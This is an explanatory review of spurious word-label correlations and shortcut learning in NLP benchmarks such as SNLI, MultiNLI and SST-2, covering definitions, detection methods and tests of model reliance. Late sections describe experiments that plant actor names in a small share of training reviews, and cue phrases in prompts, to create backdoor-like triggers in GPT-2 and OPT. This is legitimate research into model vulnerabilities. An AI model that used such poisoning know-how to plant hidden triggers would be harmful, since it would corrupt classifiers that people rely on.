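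Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. When they gave their hypothesis-only BERT classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which cut its errors by 15%. In one case the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". A camera doesn't rule out crying, but children in SNLI's captions often smile at the camera, and workers contradicted such captions by writing that the child was crying. A hypothesis-only test can't detect this pattern because it hides the whole premise.

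Dataset creators still treat low scores as evidence that a dataset is free of artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two large language models had F1 scores between 21% and 29% without the premise, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But if the researchers only prompted the models, without training them on the dataset's hypotheses, the models had no chance to learn its cues. A model could also score below chance by giving a default answer. With three equally common labels, a model that answered "neutral" every time the premise was missing would have an average F1 of about 17%.

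### What a high score leaves open

A high score shows that a model could do well without the premise, but not that a model given both sentences ignores it. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. A person who isn't shown the context has to use the giveaways, but might learn to do the task properly if given the full examples.

Elazar and colleagues also point out that the hypothesis-only classifier and the full model are separate models with different training data, so one model's score can't be used to establish how the other works. When Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises so that the correct label changed, their full RoBERTa model usually gave the new label. Elazar and colleagues tested more models and datasets and got more mixed results. How much a model relied on part of the input depended mainly on the dataset.

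## Deciding which word cues are spurious, with SST-2 as the hard case

A significance test can show that a word and a label are correlated, but not whether a classifier should use the word. "Cat" is correlated with contradiction in SNLI because workers who read about a dog often wrote about a cat. "Amazing" is correlated with praise in film reviews because people use it to praise films. Chew, Lin and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) that 92% of the SST-2 training examples containing "spielberg" are positive, although the name expresses no opinion.

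Most people would let a sentiment classifier use the word "amazing" but would object if it used "Spielberg" or "cat". This intuition is hard to turn into a definition. Researchers call a correlation spurious if a classifier shouldn't rely on it, but they disagree about which correlations those are. The most disputed cases are "amazing" and "not".

### The competency view

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single word carries information about the label, so that for every word:

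p(label | word) = 1 / (number of labels)

"Competency Problems" (Gardner et al., 2021) argues that in complex language tasks, every label should be equally likely given any single word. That probability is 1/2 for sentiment and 1/3 for NLI. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and the positive label.

Their reason is that meaning comes from combinations of words. "Amazing" can follow a negation or appear in a sarcastic remark, and a competent reader understands all of these uses. How often each use appears depends on reviewers' habits rather than on the English language itself. A classifier that relies on those frequencies has learned the habits, and a test that gives it a higher score for doing so doesn't measure understanding.

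Gardner and colleagues say that using "amazing" helps a classifier if the goal is to label film reviews accurately. It becomes a "red herring" only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

Gardner and colleagues also allow an exception. One of their analyses looks at the task of deciding which word a phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to "ate", but "with meatballs" would belong to "spaghetti". When the verb is "have" and the preposition is "of", the phrase almost never belongs to the verb. They say this strong association is not an artifact, because the grammar of modern English nearly dictates the answer. So even on their view, deciding whether a correlation is an artifact requires asking where it comes from.

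Stopping at single words is also hard to defend. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that the same reasoning applies to word pairs, since "very good" is praise but "not very good" isn't. They also argue that balancing a dataset can't remove every such correlation. Gardner and colleagues concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

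### Rival definitions

Schwartz and Stanovsky found three definitions of a spurious correlation in use. The last two columns apply them to the words above.

| Definition | A correlation is spurious if | "Cat" in SNLI | "Amazing" in SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuine | there is no real reason for it | spurious | genuine |
| Ungeneralizable | it fails in new contexts | spurious | depends on the contexts |
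| Every-word | it links any single word to a label | spurious | spurious |

The ingenuine definition is closest to ordinary intuition, but people can disagree about what counts as a real reason, as they do over negation in NLI.

The ungeneralizable definition avoids arguments about reasons, but it requires choosing new contexts and a threshold for how much failure makes a word spurious. "Amazing" should carry over from films to restaurants but will fail in a collection of sarcastic posts. "Spielberg" may carry over to another film site and then fail when the director makes a bad film. A word is therefore spurious only relative to the texts on which someone plans to use the classifier.

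Schwartz and Stanovsky object to the every-word definition because readers need default assumptions. Texts leave a lot unsaid, so a reader assumes that someone who receives a gift is happy unless told otherwise. A model that had unlearned all such defaults would have no basis for a prediction when the text gives little context. By the same reasoning, "amazing" should count as praise unless the text suggests otherwise.

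Defaults can also produce unjustified confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The writer could be pleased or disappointed, but the model labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for estimating each word's influence all put "great" or "surprise" among the top three words. One hand-picked sentence can't show how common the problem is. Schwartz and Stanovsky propose letting models decline to answer, which SST-2's two labels don't allow.

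### What happens when the word changes

None of these definitions explains why "Spielberg" seems a worse cue than "amazing". Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, explains it by asking whether the sentiment would change if the writer had used a different word. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might also dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult.

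Eisenstein calls a word *informative* if p(label | word) differs from the label's overall share, and calls the label *invariant* to a word if replacing the word never changes the label. He recommends concentrating on words that are informative even though the label is invariant to them, such as actors' names in film reviews.

He uses an artificial set of reviews to show that the two properties are independent. Each review consists of a food, "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each make up (1 + α)/4 of the data, and the other two combinations each make up (1 − α)/4. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is therefore (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive, although swapping the foods would never change a review's sentiment. Setting α to 0 removes the correlation.

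The adjectives are harder to balance. A positive review can say "is great" or "isn't disappointing", and a negative one "is disappointing" or "isn't great". Let *a* be the share of positive reviews that use a negation and *b* the share of negative reviews that do. If the two labels are equally common:

p(positive | positive adjective) = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *b*)

p(positive | negation) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

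| Positive reviews with a negation, *a* | Negative reviews with a negation, *b* | p(positive \| positive adjective) | p(positive \| negation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 83% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the last row meets the competency condition, and it requires half of all reviews to use phrases such as "isn't disappointing". In the first row, "great" predicts praise because most sentences contain no negation, not because writers were careless or biased. In the last row, neither "great" nor "isn't" predicts anything by itself, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Whether a word predicts the label is therefore a separate question from whether it affects the label. Counts alone can answer only the first, so Eisenstein concludes that identifying a spurious correlation takes knowledge of the task.

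Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the idea of changing a word into two probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example loses its label when another word that fits the context replaces the word.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that an example with a different label gains the label when someone adds the word.

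A film title such as "Titanic" normally has a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency of zero. "Not" has a high probability of necessity because removing it often changes the label, but a low probability of sufficiency because adding it doesn't guarantee any particular label. Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word.

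To estimate necessity for NLI, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 examples and then labelled the results themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for an exclamation mark pattern they planted in the data. With 20 examples, the standard error on 0.8 is about 0.09, but the estimate is still clearly above zero.

These values are averages, and individual sentences can differ from them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a review that compares a film to "Titanic", where the title does affect the sentiment. SST-2's training set has the positive example "it 's robert duvall !", where the actor's name is nearly the only basis for the label.

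They also write that p(label | word) is uniform for a word with zero necessity and zero sufficiency. That holds only if nothing else links the word to the label. Their own "Titanic" example breaks the rule, because a collection with many favourable reviews of famous films links the title to praise. Eisenstein's pizza example also breaks it.

These tests give a different result for "cat" than for "Spielberg." If the premise is "A dog is running," the hypothesis "A cat is running" may be a contradiction, and changing "cat" to "animal" makes it an entailment. A classifier should therefore use "cat" to check whether the hypothesis agrees with the premise, rather than infer a contradiction from the word alone.

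### "Not" in both datasets

In NLI, a reader often needs "not" to find the right label. Joshi and colleagues pair the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts the premise only because of the "not". But the correlation between negation and contradiction also reflects crowdworkers' habit of negating the caption. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the correlation as a feature of crowdsourced data that is absent from text produced under more natural conditions.

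Both causes can act on the same word. In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, according to *UNMASK*. With three equally common labels, that means about 59% of the examples containing "never" are contradictions. We can't tell from the count how much of the excess over 33% comes from the meaning of "never" and how much from the workers' habits.

In SST-2, "not" can become a cue without any such habit, as the second row of the table above shows. If reviewers say "isn't great" more often than "isn't disappointing", negation will predict criticism. In Hugging Face's copy of SST-2, 11 of the first 100 training examples contain "not", "n't", "no" or "never", and eight of those 11 are labeled negative. The three positive ones include "has n't lost his touch" and a film that "does n't follow the stale" storyline of its genre. Eleven examples are too few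 to estimate how often sentences with these words are negative, but they fit the expected pattern.

Human annotators who checked Chew and colleagues' results confirmed "not" as a spurious word in SST-2. Joshi and colleagues say that even an ideal reader must rely on it. These judgements are compatible, because "not" changes the sentiment of a review but doesn't determine it on its own. Deleting "not" because it is spurious would be a mistake. For example, the phrase "just not a thrilling movie", from a negative example in SST-2, would become praise.

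### When one word is the whole text

SST-2 poses a further problem for the competency view because some of its training examples are single words. The first 100 include "disappointments", labeled negative, and "heroes", "sharply" and "generates", all labeled positive. If the whole text is "amazing", "positive" is the correct answer, because there is no context that could change it.

Gardner and colleagues assume that each piece of a text is largely uninformative about the whole. This assumption fails for a one-word text such as "amazing", because the word is the whole text. Across the dataset, p(positive | "amazing") could still be 50%, but only if negative examples containing the word, such as "far from amazing", were as numerous as positive ones, including the one-word example.

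The training set therefore partly records how raters judged single words. Some of these labels are useful, such as the one for "disappointments", but others are doubtful, such as the one for "generates", which expresses no identifiable opinion. The development and test sets don't have this problem with single words. The number of phrases also depends on the version. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) describes one with 98,794 training phrases, nearly 50% more than GLUE's.

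The example also shows that the competency condition describes the mix of texts in a collection, not the meaning of a word. "Amazing" means the same thing whether or not the collection is balanced, so the condition makes more sense as a requirement for a test set than as a judgment about the word.

It is less clear that training data should meet the condition. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) compares a BERT model trained on SST's 8,544 whole sentences with one trained on 155,019 labelled phrases. On the five-grade test, the sentence-trained model scored 53.0% and the phrase-trained model 55.1%. On a separate set of difficult sentences, the phrase-trained model did much better with negation and with words that strengthen or weaken an opinion, but worse with irony. Training on examples in which a single word settles the label evidently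 didn't stop the model from learning how words combine. Seeing "funny" and "not funny" with opposite labels may even have helped. However, the phrase-trained model also had 18 times as many examples, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Sorting words automatically

Checking every correlated word by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it by looking for words that predict the label without affecting it. They then check the results against human judgements.

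For each sentence containing a given word, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* takes up to five words on either side and uses BERT to find the most similar context without that word. It then averages the difference in labels across these pairs, counting positive as 1 and negative as −1. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" is positive, and its match, which has "rare" in place of "refreshing", is negative, so the difference is 2. A phrase about the direction of "spielberg" matches one about the direction of "kevin", and both are positive, so the difference is 0.

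Small datasets often lack good matches, so the method passes the average difference, the similarity of the matches and several other measures to a second classifier, trained on words that people have marked as spurious or genuine. The film data were the Pang and Lee sentences, not SST-2 itself. With 90 spurious and 174 genuine words, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.776, which means it rated a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one about 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The AUC was 0.657 for Kindle book reviews, 0.823 for toxic Wikipedia comments and 0.686 for toxic tweets. A version trained on words from the Kindle reviews reached 0.741 on the film reviews, so a new dataset may not need its own marked words.

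Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, look for words whose importance changes between datasets. They trained BERT on SST-2, ranked words by attention, the weight BERT gives each word when it combines them, and compared the ranking with one for Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. A word that matters only for films is suspect but may still be genuine. "Ambitious", for example, is praise for a film and rare in restaurant reviews. Wang and colleagues therefore also replaced each suspect word with synonyms and kept it on the list only if the model's accuracy changed enough.

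Three Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. If it didn't, it counted as a true shortcut. Comparing SST-2 with Yelp raised the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words only from 2% to 4%. The synonym test raised it to 32%.

Chew and colleagues' method needs only one dataset. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words it treats as similar have similar lists. Before training on SST-2, the nearest neighbours of "spielberg" included "spiegel" and "goldberg". Afterwards they included "exquisite" and "remarkable". The method finds a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after training, rates them with a sentiment classifier, and averages the change in the predicted probability of a positive label.

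To test this score, Chew and colleagues filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative. The score for "movie" was 67.4, compared with 0.09 after training on unfiltered reviews. "Film", which they had left alone, scored 0.03. On real datasets, the score is less trustworthy because the classifier that rates the neighbours has learned from the same biased data.

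The table gives the share of each method's top words that annotators confirmed as spurious. Jigsaw is a set of online comments labelled toxic or not.

| Method | Dataset | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SST-2, compared with Yelp | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| Wang and colleagues | Yelp, compared with SST-2 | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Wang and colleagues | Amazon kitchen reviews, compared with electronics | 100% | 100% | 100% |
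| Chew and colleagues | SST-2 | 60% | 50% | 53% |
| Chew and colleagues | Amazon reviews | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Chew and colleagues | Jigsaw | 50% | 45% | 43% |

The perfect score on kitchen reviews is weak evidence about performance on film reviews, because brand names such as Cuisinart and Pyrex were so prominent in the kitchen reviews that 78% of the top 50 words were already true shortcuts before any comparison. On SST-2, the neighbourhood method looks better than the stability method, but different annotators judged different lists of words. Even the neighbourhood method was wrong about roughly half of the words it flagged as spurious.

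The annotators' judgments can also be questioned. Wang and colleagues' list of confirmed shortcuts for SST-2 includes "recycled", and Chew and colleagues' includes "problem". But a reviewer who calls a plot recycled is usually complaining. Asking whether a word determines the sentiment by itself is a strict test that many words that contribute to an opinion would fail.

These figures also leave out the spurious words that a method misses. Wang and colleagues could measure such misses in a set of biographies of surgeons and physicians, where they knew that 12 gendered words and titles were shortcuts. Their top 50 words included nine of the 12.

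Comparing datasets has a particular weakness for NLI. *UNMASK* points out that the method works only if one of the datasets lacks the cue, which is unlikely if both used the same annotation procedure. "Nobody" could therefore look like a genuine cue in a comparison of SNLI with MultiNLI.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

Whether a classifier should use a word depends on what the classifier or the test is for.

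| Word | Predicting labels on similar text | Carrying over to new text | Measuring understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" in SST-2 | use | ignore | balance in the test set |
| "Amazing" in SST-2 | use | use with its context | balance in the test set |
| "Not" in either dataset | use | use with its context | balance in the test set |
| "Cat" in SNLI | use | use only in comparison with the premise | balance in the test set |

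When a classifier will be used on text similar to its training data, any cue that holds up on held-out examples is worth keeping. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* reports that removing spurious words gradually lowered overall performance on its film reviews. Words for groups of people are an exception. Chew and colleagues found that 89% of the Jigsaw comments containing "gay" are toxic, and a classifier that relied on the word would flag harmless comments about gay people. Schwartz and Stanovsky otherwise defend default assumptions, but they also exclude social biases of this kind.

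If the classifier has to work on new text, each strong cue needs a replacement test. The test replaces the word in about 20 examples with another of the same kind, and an annotator labels the results by hand. If the label never changes, as with most directors' names, the classifier should ignore the word. If the label often changes, the classifier needs the word, and the training data should include examples in which the context reverses its usual effect. For NLI, the annotator must see the premise.

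A test of understanding should come as close as possible to the competency condition, using whole sentences in which "amazing" appears as often in criticism as in praise. A model then can't score well by relying on single words, though it could still rely on pairs of words. Such a test is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary reviews, where "amazing" is usually praise, so it should supplement the ordinary test set.

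## Testing whether a trained model relies on the cues

A model can learn a word cue in the training data as a shortcut, but it may not. The cue may be too rare, or the rest of the sentence may predict the label better. To find out whether the model relies on the cue, a tester has to compare the model's predictions on inputs with and without it.

Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *What do Deep Networks Like to Read?*, compared the cues in a dataset with the words a classifier responds to. They trained a recurrent network on SST-2, froze it, and then trained a second network to rewrite sentences so that the classifier would give the opposite label. The rewrites succeeded 98% of the time. By PMI, the top positive words in the data were "best", "love" and "fun", but the rewriter's top positive words were "but", "come" and "it". The two rankings had a correlation of 0.49 for positive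 words and 0.54 for negative ones, where 1 means the same order. For SNLI contradictions, the correlation was 0.37, although words such as "sleeping" and "cat" appeared in both lists. Some of the mismatch may come from the rewriter, because it also had to stay close to the original sentence.

### Single-word inputs

The simplest test is to give the model only one word. Gardner and colleagues did this with an ALBERT model trained on SNLI and a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, a much smaller NLI dataset. They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label for which its z-statistic was highest. For each label, they picked the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest. They ran the model on each word twice, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the two probabilities the model gave to the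 word's label.

| Model and dataset | Label | Extra probability for high-z words, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, SNLI | entailment | 14.7 |
| ALBERT, SNLI | neutral | 7.9 |
| ALBERT, SNLI | contradiction | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa, RTE | entailment | 2.2 |

The SNLI model leans towards the label that the data associate with each high-z word. Many of these words, such as "for" and "to", are common and too weakly tied to a label to work as universal triggers.

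Gardner and colleagues attribute the small effect on RTE to the dataset's size, about a hundredth of SNLI's. Because z shrinks as a dataset gets smaller, RTE's high-z group may include more words that got there by chance. The two models also differ.

Averaging the shifts for the premise and the hypothesis could hide part of the effect. SNLI's premises carry almost no information about the label, so a model might respond only to words in the hypothesis. The shift for the hypothesis would then be twice the average.

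Gardner and colleagues warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural, but they used them because swapping high-z words for low-z words in real sentences would mostly produce nonsense. A model given only "for" has no other words to use, and it may not use the same association when it has a full premise and hypothesis. The test therefore shows that the model has learned the association, but not how often it affects an ordinary prediction.

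### Examples where the cue and the label disagree

Another test takes real test sentences that contain a cue and compares the model's accuracy on those with the cue's usual label to its accuracy on the rest. *No More Distractions* (Chen, 2024), a course project, reports this comparison for an ELECTRA-small model that scored 89.1% on SNLI overall.

| Word | Accuracy, usual label | Accuracy, other labels | Gap in points |
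|---|---|---|---|
| friends | 96% | 71% | 25 |
| asleep | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| alone | 100% | 85% | 15 |
| outdoors | 98% | 83% | 15 |
| swimming | 99% | 85% | 14 |
| sleeping | 98% | 85% | 13 |
| inside | 94% | 82% | 12 |
| cat | 95% | 94% | 1 |
| tv | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The average gap is about 13 points, and no word has a gap in the other direction. The result for "cat" means little, because Chen's word matching also counted "catch" as "cat".

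The individual gaps are imprecise. "Sleeping" occurs in about 1% of hypotheses, or about 100 in SNLI's test set, and perhaps 20 of those have a label other than the one the word usually goes with. At 85% accuracy, the standard error on 20 examples is about 8 percentage points. Chen also counted words in premises, which makes the groups somewhat larger.

This test works worst for the strongest cues because they have the fewest exceptions. In the training-set counts by Serrano and colleagues, "nobody" occurs in only 13 pairs that aren't contradictions. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about 0.25 such pairs on average, so someone would have to write the exceptions for the test.

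The two groups also differ in more than the cue. An entailment with "sleeping" might be harder than a contradiction with "sleeping". A fairer test uses only examples whose correct label is *not* the cue's usual label, and compares how often the model wrongly predicts that usual label with and without the cue. *UNMASK* used this as a screening step, and all ten patterns it had selected from MultiNLI passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. A stricter test confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so passing the screen does not prove that the model uses the cue. Accuracy on the hard subset applies a similar idea to all the hypothesis cues at once.

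### Word importance

Importance methods estimate how much each word contributed to one prediction. The most direct is leave-one-out, which deletes a word and measures the change in the model's probability for its chosen label:

importance(word) = p(label | sentence) − p(label | sentence without the word)

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied this to a recurrent network that scored 81.2% on SNLI. Because neural networks can give a label a very high probability even when the text is meaningless, they also tried a version that replaces the probability with *conformity*, the share of the most similar training examples that the network assigns to the same label. Similarity is measured between the network's internal representations of the examples.

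For each of the best-known cues, they ranked the words of every hypothesis that contained it, with 1 as the most important.

| Word | Label | Average rank, probability | Average rank, conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 2.34 | 1.64 |
| cat | contradiction | 3.62 | 1.42 |
| no | contradiction | 5.74 | 2.53 |
| tall | neutral | 2.61 | 1.09 |
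| animal | entailment | 4.73 | 2.00 |
| outdoors | entailment | 3.26 | 2.93 |

A random word in an eight-word hypothesis would have an average importance rank of 4.5. "Nobody" was the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction, whether importance was measured by probability or by conformity. The ranks of most other words depend on the method. For example, "no" is less important than a random word by probability but much more important by conformity.

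Even a perfect score for "nobody" doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut. If the premise describes a man in a red cap, "nobody" is the word that makes "Nobody wears a cap" false, and a careful reader would also call it the most important. The network's mistakes are more informative. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the premise describes a man in a blue shirt and the hypothesis is "a man is wearing a black shirt". The network answered entailment, and the method gave high importance to "wearing" instead of the colour.

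Wallace and colleagues found a similar problem in sentiment. They made 66 test sentences by replacing "great" in positive reviews with words such as "wonderful" and putting "terribly" in front, where it only strengthens the praise. Yet when they ranked words from most negative to most positive, the average rank of "terribly" was 1.7 by probability and 7.9 by conformity. Leave-one-out measures the model's own probability, so the rank of 1.7 means that adding "terribly" usually made the model less sure that the review was positive, although Wallace and colleagues treat that rank as a flaw in the method.

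Leave-one-out can also miss cues. If a review contains four words that convey the same opinion, deleting one of them barely changes the prediction, even if the model relies entirely on such words.

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) measured how important each word was to a model's predictions across a whole training set. They used integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input changes in steps from a blank to the real text. They checked whether the most important words were among the top 5% by local mutual information (LMI) with a label. For BERT on MultiNLI, the most important word was in that group in 25% of examples, and 66% of examples had at least one of their three most important words in it. Du and colleagues conclude that the model overuses these words. But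 LMI favours common words, so the top 5% of the vocabulary could easily account for more than a quarter of the words in a typical sentence. The figures need a comparison with randomly chosen words.

### Removing or replacing the cue

A stronger test is to rewrite an example to remove the cue without changing the correct label. If the prediction changes, the model was relying on the cue or on something else that the edit changed.

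*UNMASK*, from August 2026, automates this process. GPT-4o reads batches of unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that can check any example. The system removes faulty and duplicate patterns, uses one part of the data to test whether each remaining pattern correlates with a label, and repeats the test on another part. For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and ten made the final list.

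After screening, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label is still correct. *UNMASK* counts a pattern as used if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

| Pattern in MultiNLI | Label | Average change in points | Confirmed for |
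|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | −15.0 | both |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words shared | entailment | −13.2 | both |
| Shared words make up over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | −11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | −8.6 | both |
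| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | −7.9 | both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | −6.7 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | −7.4 | neither |

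The changes appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the three patterns confirmed only for BERT. (The table also shows that the odds ratio of 2.86, which *UNMASK*'s introduction gives for "never", belongs to the whole group of negation words.)

The last pattern correlates most strongly with its label, with an odds ratio of 10. *UNMASK* cites it as proof that a model need not rely on a strong cue in the data. But the average change was about as large as for negation, and the test had only 27 pairs, so it would probably have missed a real effect of this size. RoBERTa's results are better evidence, because it responded little to three patterns that clearly affected BERT, although both models had the same training data.

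An edit may change the correct label, which is a weakness of the method. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that five no longer clearly had the original label. Some of the five had replaced "never" with "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the label, even a perfect classifier's probability for the original label could fall by up to 10 points on average, which is more than most of the drops for contradiction. Label changes can't explain the difference between BERT and RoBERTa, because both were tested on the same edits, but they could explain part of the drop where both models' probabilities fell. The edits also often removed several patterns at once, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of one pattern.

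*UNMASK* found no shortcuts in sentiment classification. On SST-2, five of its ten word groups had enough examples to test, and removing those words changed BERT's probability by an average of only 0.26 points. On IMDB, the average change was 0.67 points across eight groups. Both results come from a single training run. *UNMASK* attributes them to words such as "terrific" carrying the sentiment that the task is about.

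The test's design may also explain the result. An edit that removes "terrific" but keeps the review positive will often substitute another favourable word, so a classifier that only counted favourable words would pass. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but not that it takes account of how words combine. The ten groups also contained only opinion words and phrases, so the test doesn't cover names such as "spielberg".

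Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested names as cues by planting them in IMDB reviews. Swapping one actor's name for another doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, so the label stays correct. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews (the "good" actor) and another's only in negative ones (the "bad" actor). Reviews with planted names made up just 0.3% of the training set. They trained GPT-2 as a classifier and then tested each review with three different names.

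| Review | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The wrong name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. When planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with the wrong name. The wrong name still lowered accuracy by 4 points when each name appeared in only 0.1% of reviews and only 80% of those reviews had the usual label. The share for "spielberg" in SST-2 is 92%, which is higher than that 80%, so a name like this could affect predictions if it occurred often enough.

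### Pairs of original and edited reviews

Editors can also deliberately change a text so that its correct label changes. A contrast set consists of test examples and slightly edited versions of them, which usually have a different correct label. Suppose one review calls a Spielberg film a joy and the edited version calls it a bore. A classifier that relies on the name will give both the same label, so it will get one of the two right, an accuracy of 50%. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, the classifier scores zero.

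Pairs like this don't reveal every shortcut. A classifier that only associates "joy" with the positive label and "bore" with the negative label will get both right. To test whether a classifier relies on opinion words, the editor has to keep those words and change the context, for example by turning "a joy" into "anything but a joy".

It is also important to score each original example together with its edited version. Gardner and colleagues examined an existing set of edited IMDB reviews in which every edit had reversed the label. The correlations between words and labels were much the same as in the original reviews, as one would expect if editors mostly replace favourable words with unfavourable ones and vice versa. A classifier that relies on word cues can therefore do well on the edited reviews alone. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the edits changed the answer less than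 half the time for a typical word, and most of the word correlations disappeared.

### Why training favours word cues

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, which is usually −log p(correct label), averaged over the examples. With three labels, a classifier that gives each label equal probability has a loss of log 3, or about 1.10. The table shows how far the loss falls on examples with a given pattern if the classifier learns only how often each label occurs with that pattern. The values hold if the other two labels are equally common.

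| Pattern in SNLI | Share with the usual label | Loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 99.5% | 0.03 | 97% |
| "sleeping" | 84% | 0.55 | 50% |
| Added function word, such as "for" | 50.5% | 1.04 | 6% |

Once a classifier has learned the rule for "nobody", those examples provide almost no further training signal for comparing the hypothesis with the premise. The 13 exceptions still have a high loss, but they are a tiny part of more than half a million examples. The rule for "sleeping" leaves half of the loss, so the classifier can still lower its loss a lot by using the premise.

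A word cue is also simple, because the classifier needs to detect only one word, whereas inference requires it to match words across two sentences and work out how they relate. Du and colleagues report that BERT-type models pick up shortcut features in the first few iterations of training, when the loss falls fastest, and learn less common features later. They use this to score how likely each example is to lead the model to a shortcut, by comparing the words that mattered after the first pass through the data with those that mattered at the end. The comparison is harder to interpret because they froze BERT during the first pass and trained only the layers on top, so the model could learn only what those layers could extract from BERT's existing representations.

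Gardner and colleagues add that ordinary datasets rarely contain two nearly identical texts with different labels. One word can reverse the answer, so the correct rule has to be sensitive to small changes, but a random sample of texts seldom tests this. If training tends to produce simple rules, and simple rules tend to be sensitive to fewer small changes, the model can fit the data without learning when a word such as "not" matters.

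Eshuijs and colleagues traced how the planted names affect GPT-2's prediction. They ran the model on a review with the bad actor's name and again with a random name, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the prediction. An early layer detects the name. Near the end of the network, a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) then carry a signal for one label from the name to the position where the model makes its prediction. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so what it computes at the name can't depend on anything later in the review.

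To check this explanation, they kept a random name in positive reviews and copied in only the values from that pathway. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the reviews contained the bad actor's name. The pathway therefore accounts for just over half of the effect in positive reviews.

### Prompted language models

Many people now use a general-purpose language model as a classifier by describing the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few labelled examples. This doesn't train the model on the dataset, so one might expect the model not to rely on the dataset's cues.

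Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, found that large language models can pick up a cue from the prompt itself. They gave models four labelled examples and added either the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of the examples with one label. They then added the same text to test examples with the other label. The table shows the results on SST-2 for GPT-2 and OPT, a family of models from 2022.

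| Model | Normal accuracy | Change with planted word | Change with planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 63.3% | −51.1 | −48.1 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.1% | −5.8 | −21.8 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 86.1% | −0.8 | −27.4 |
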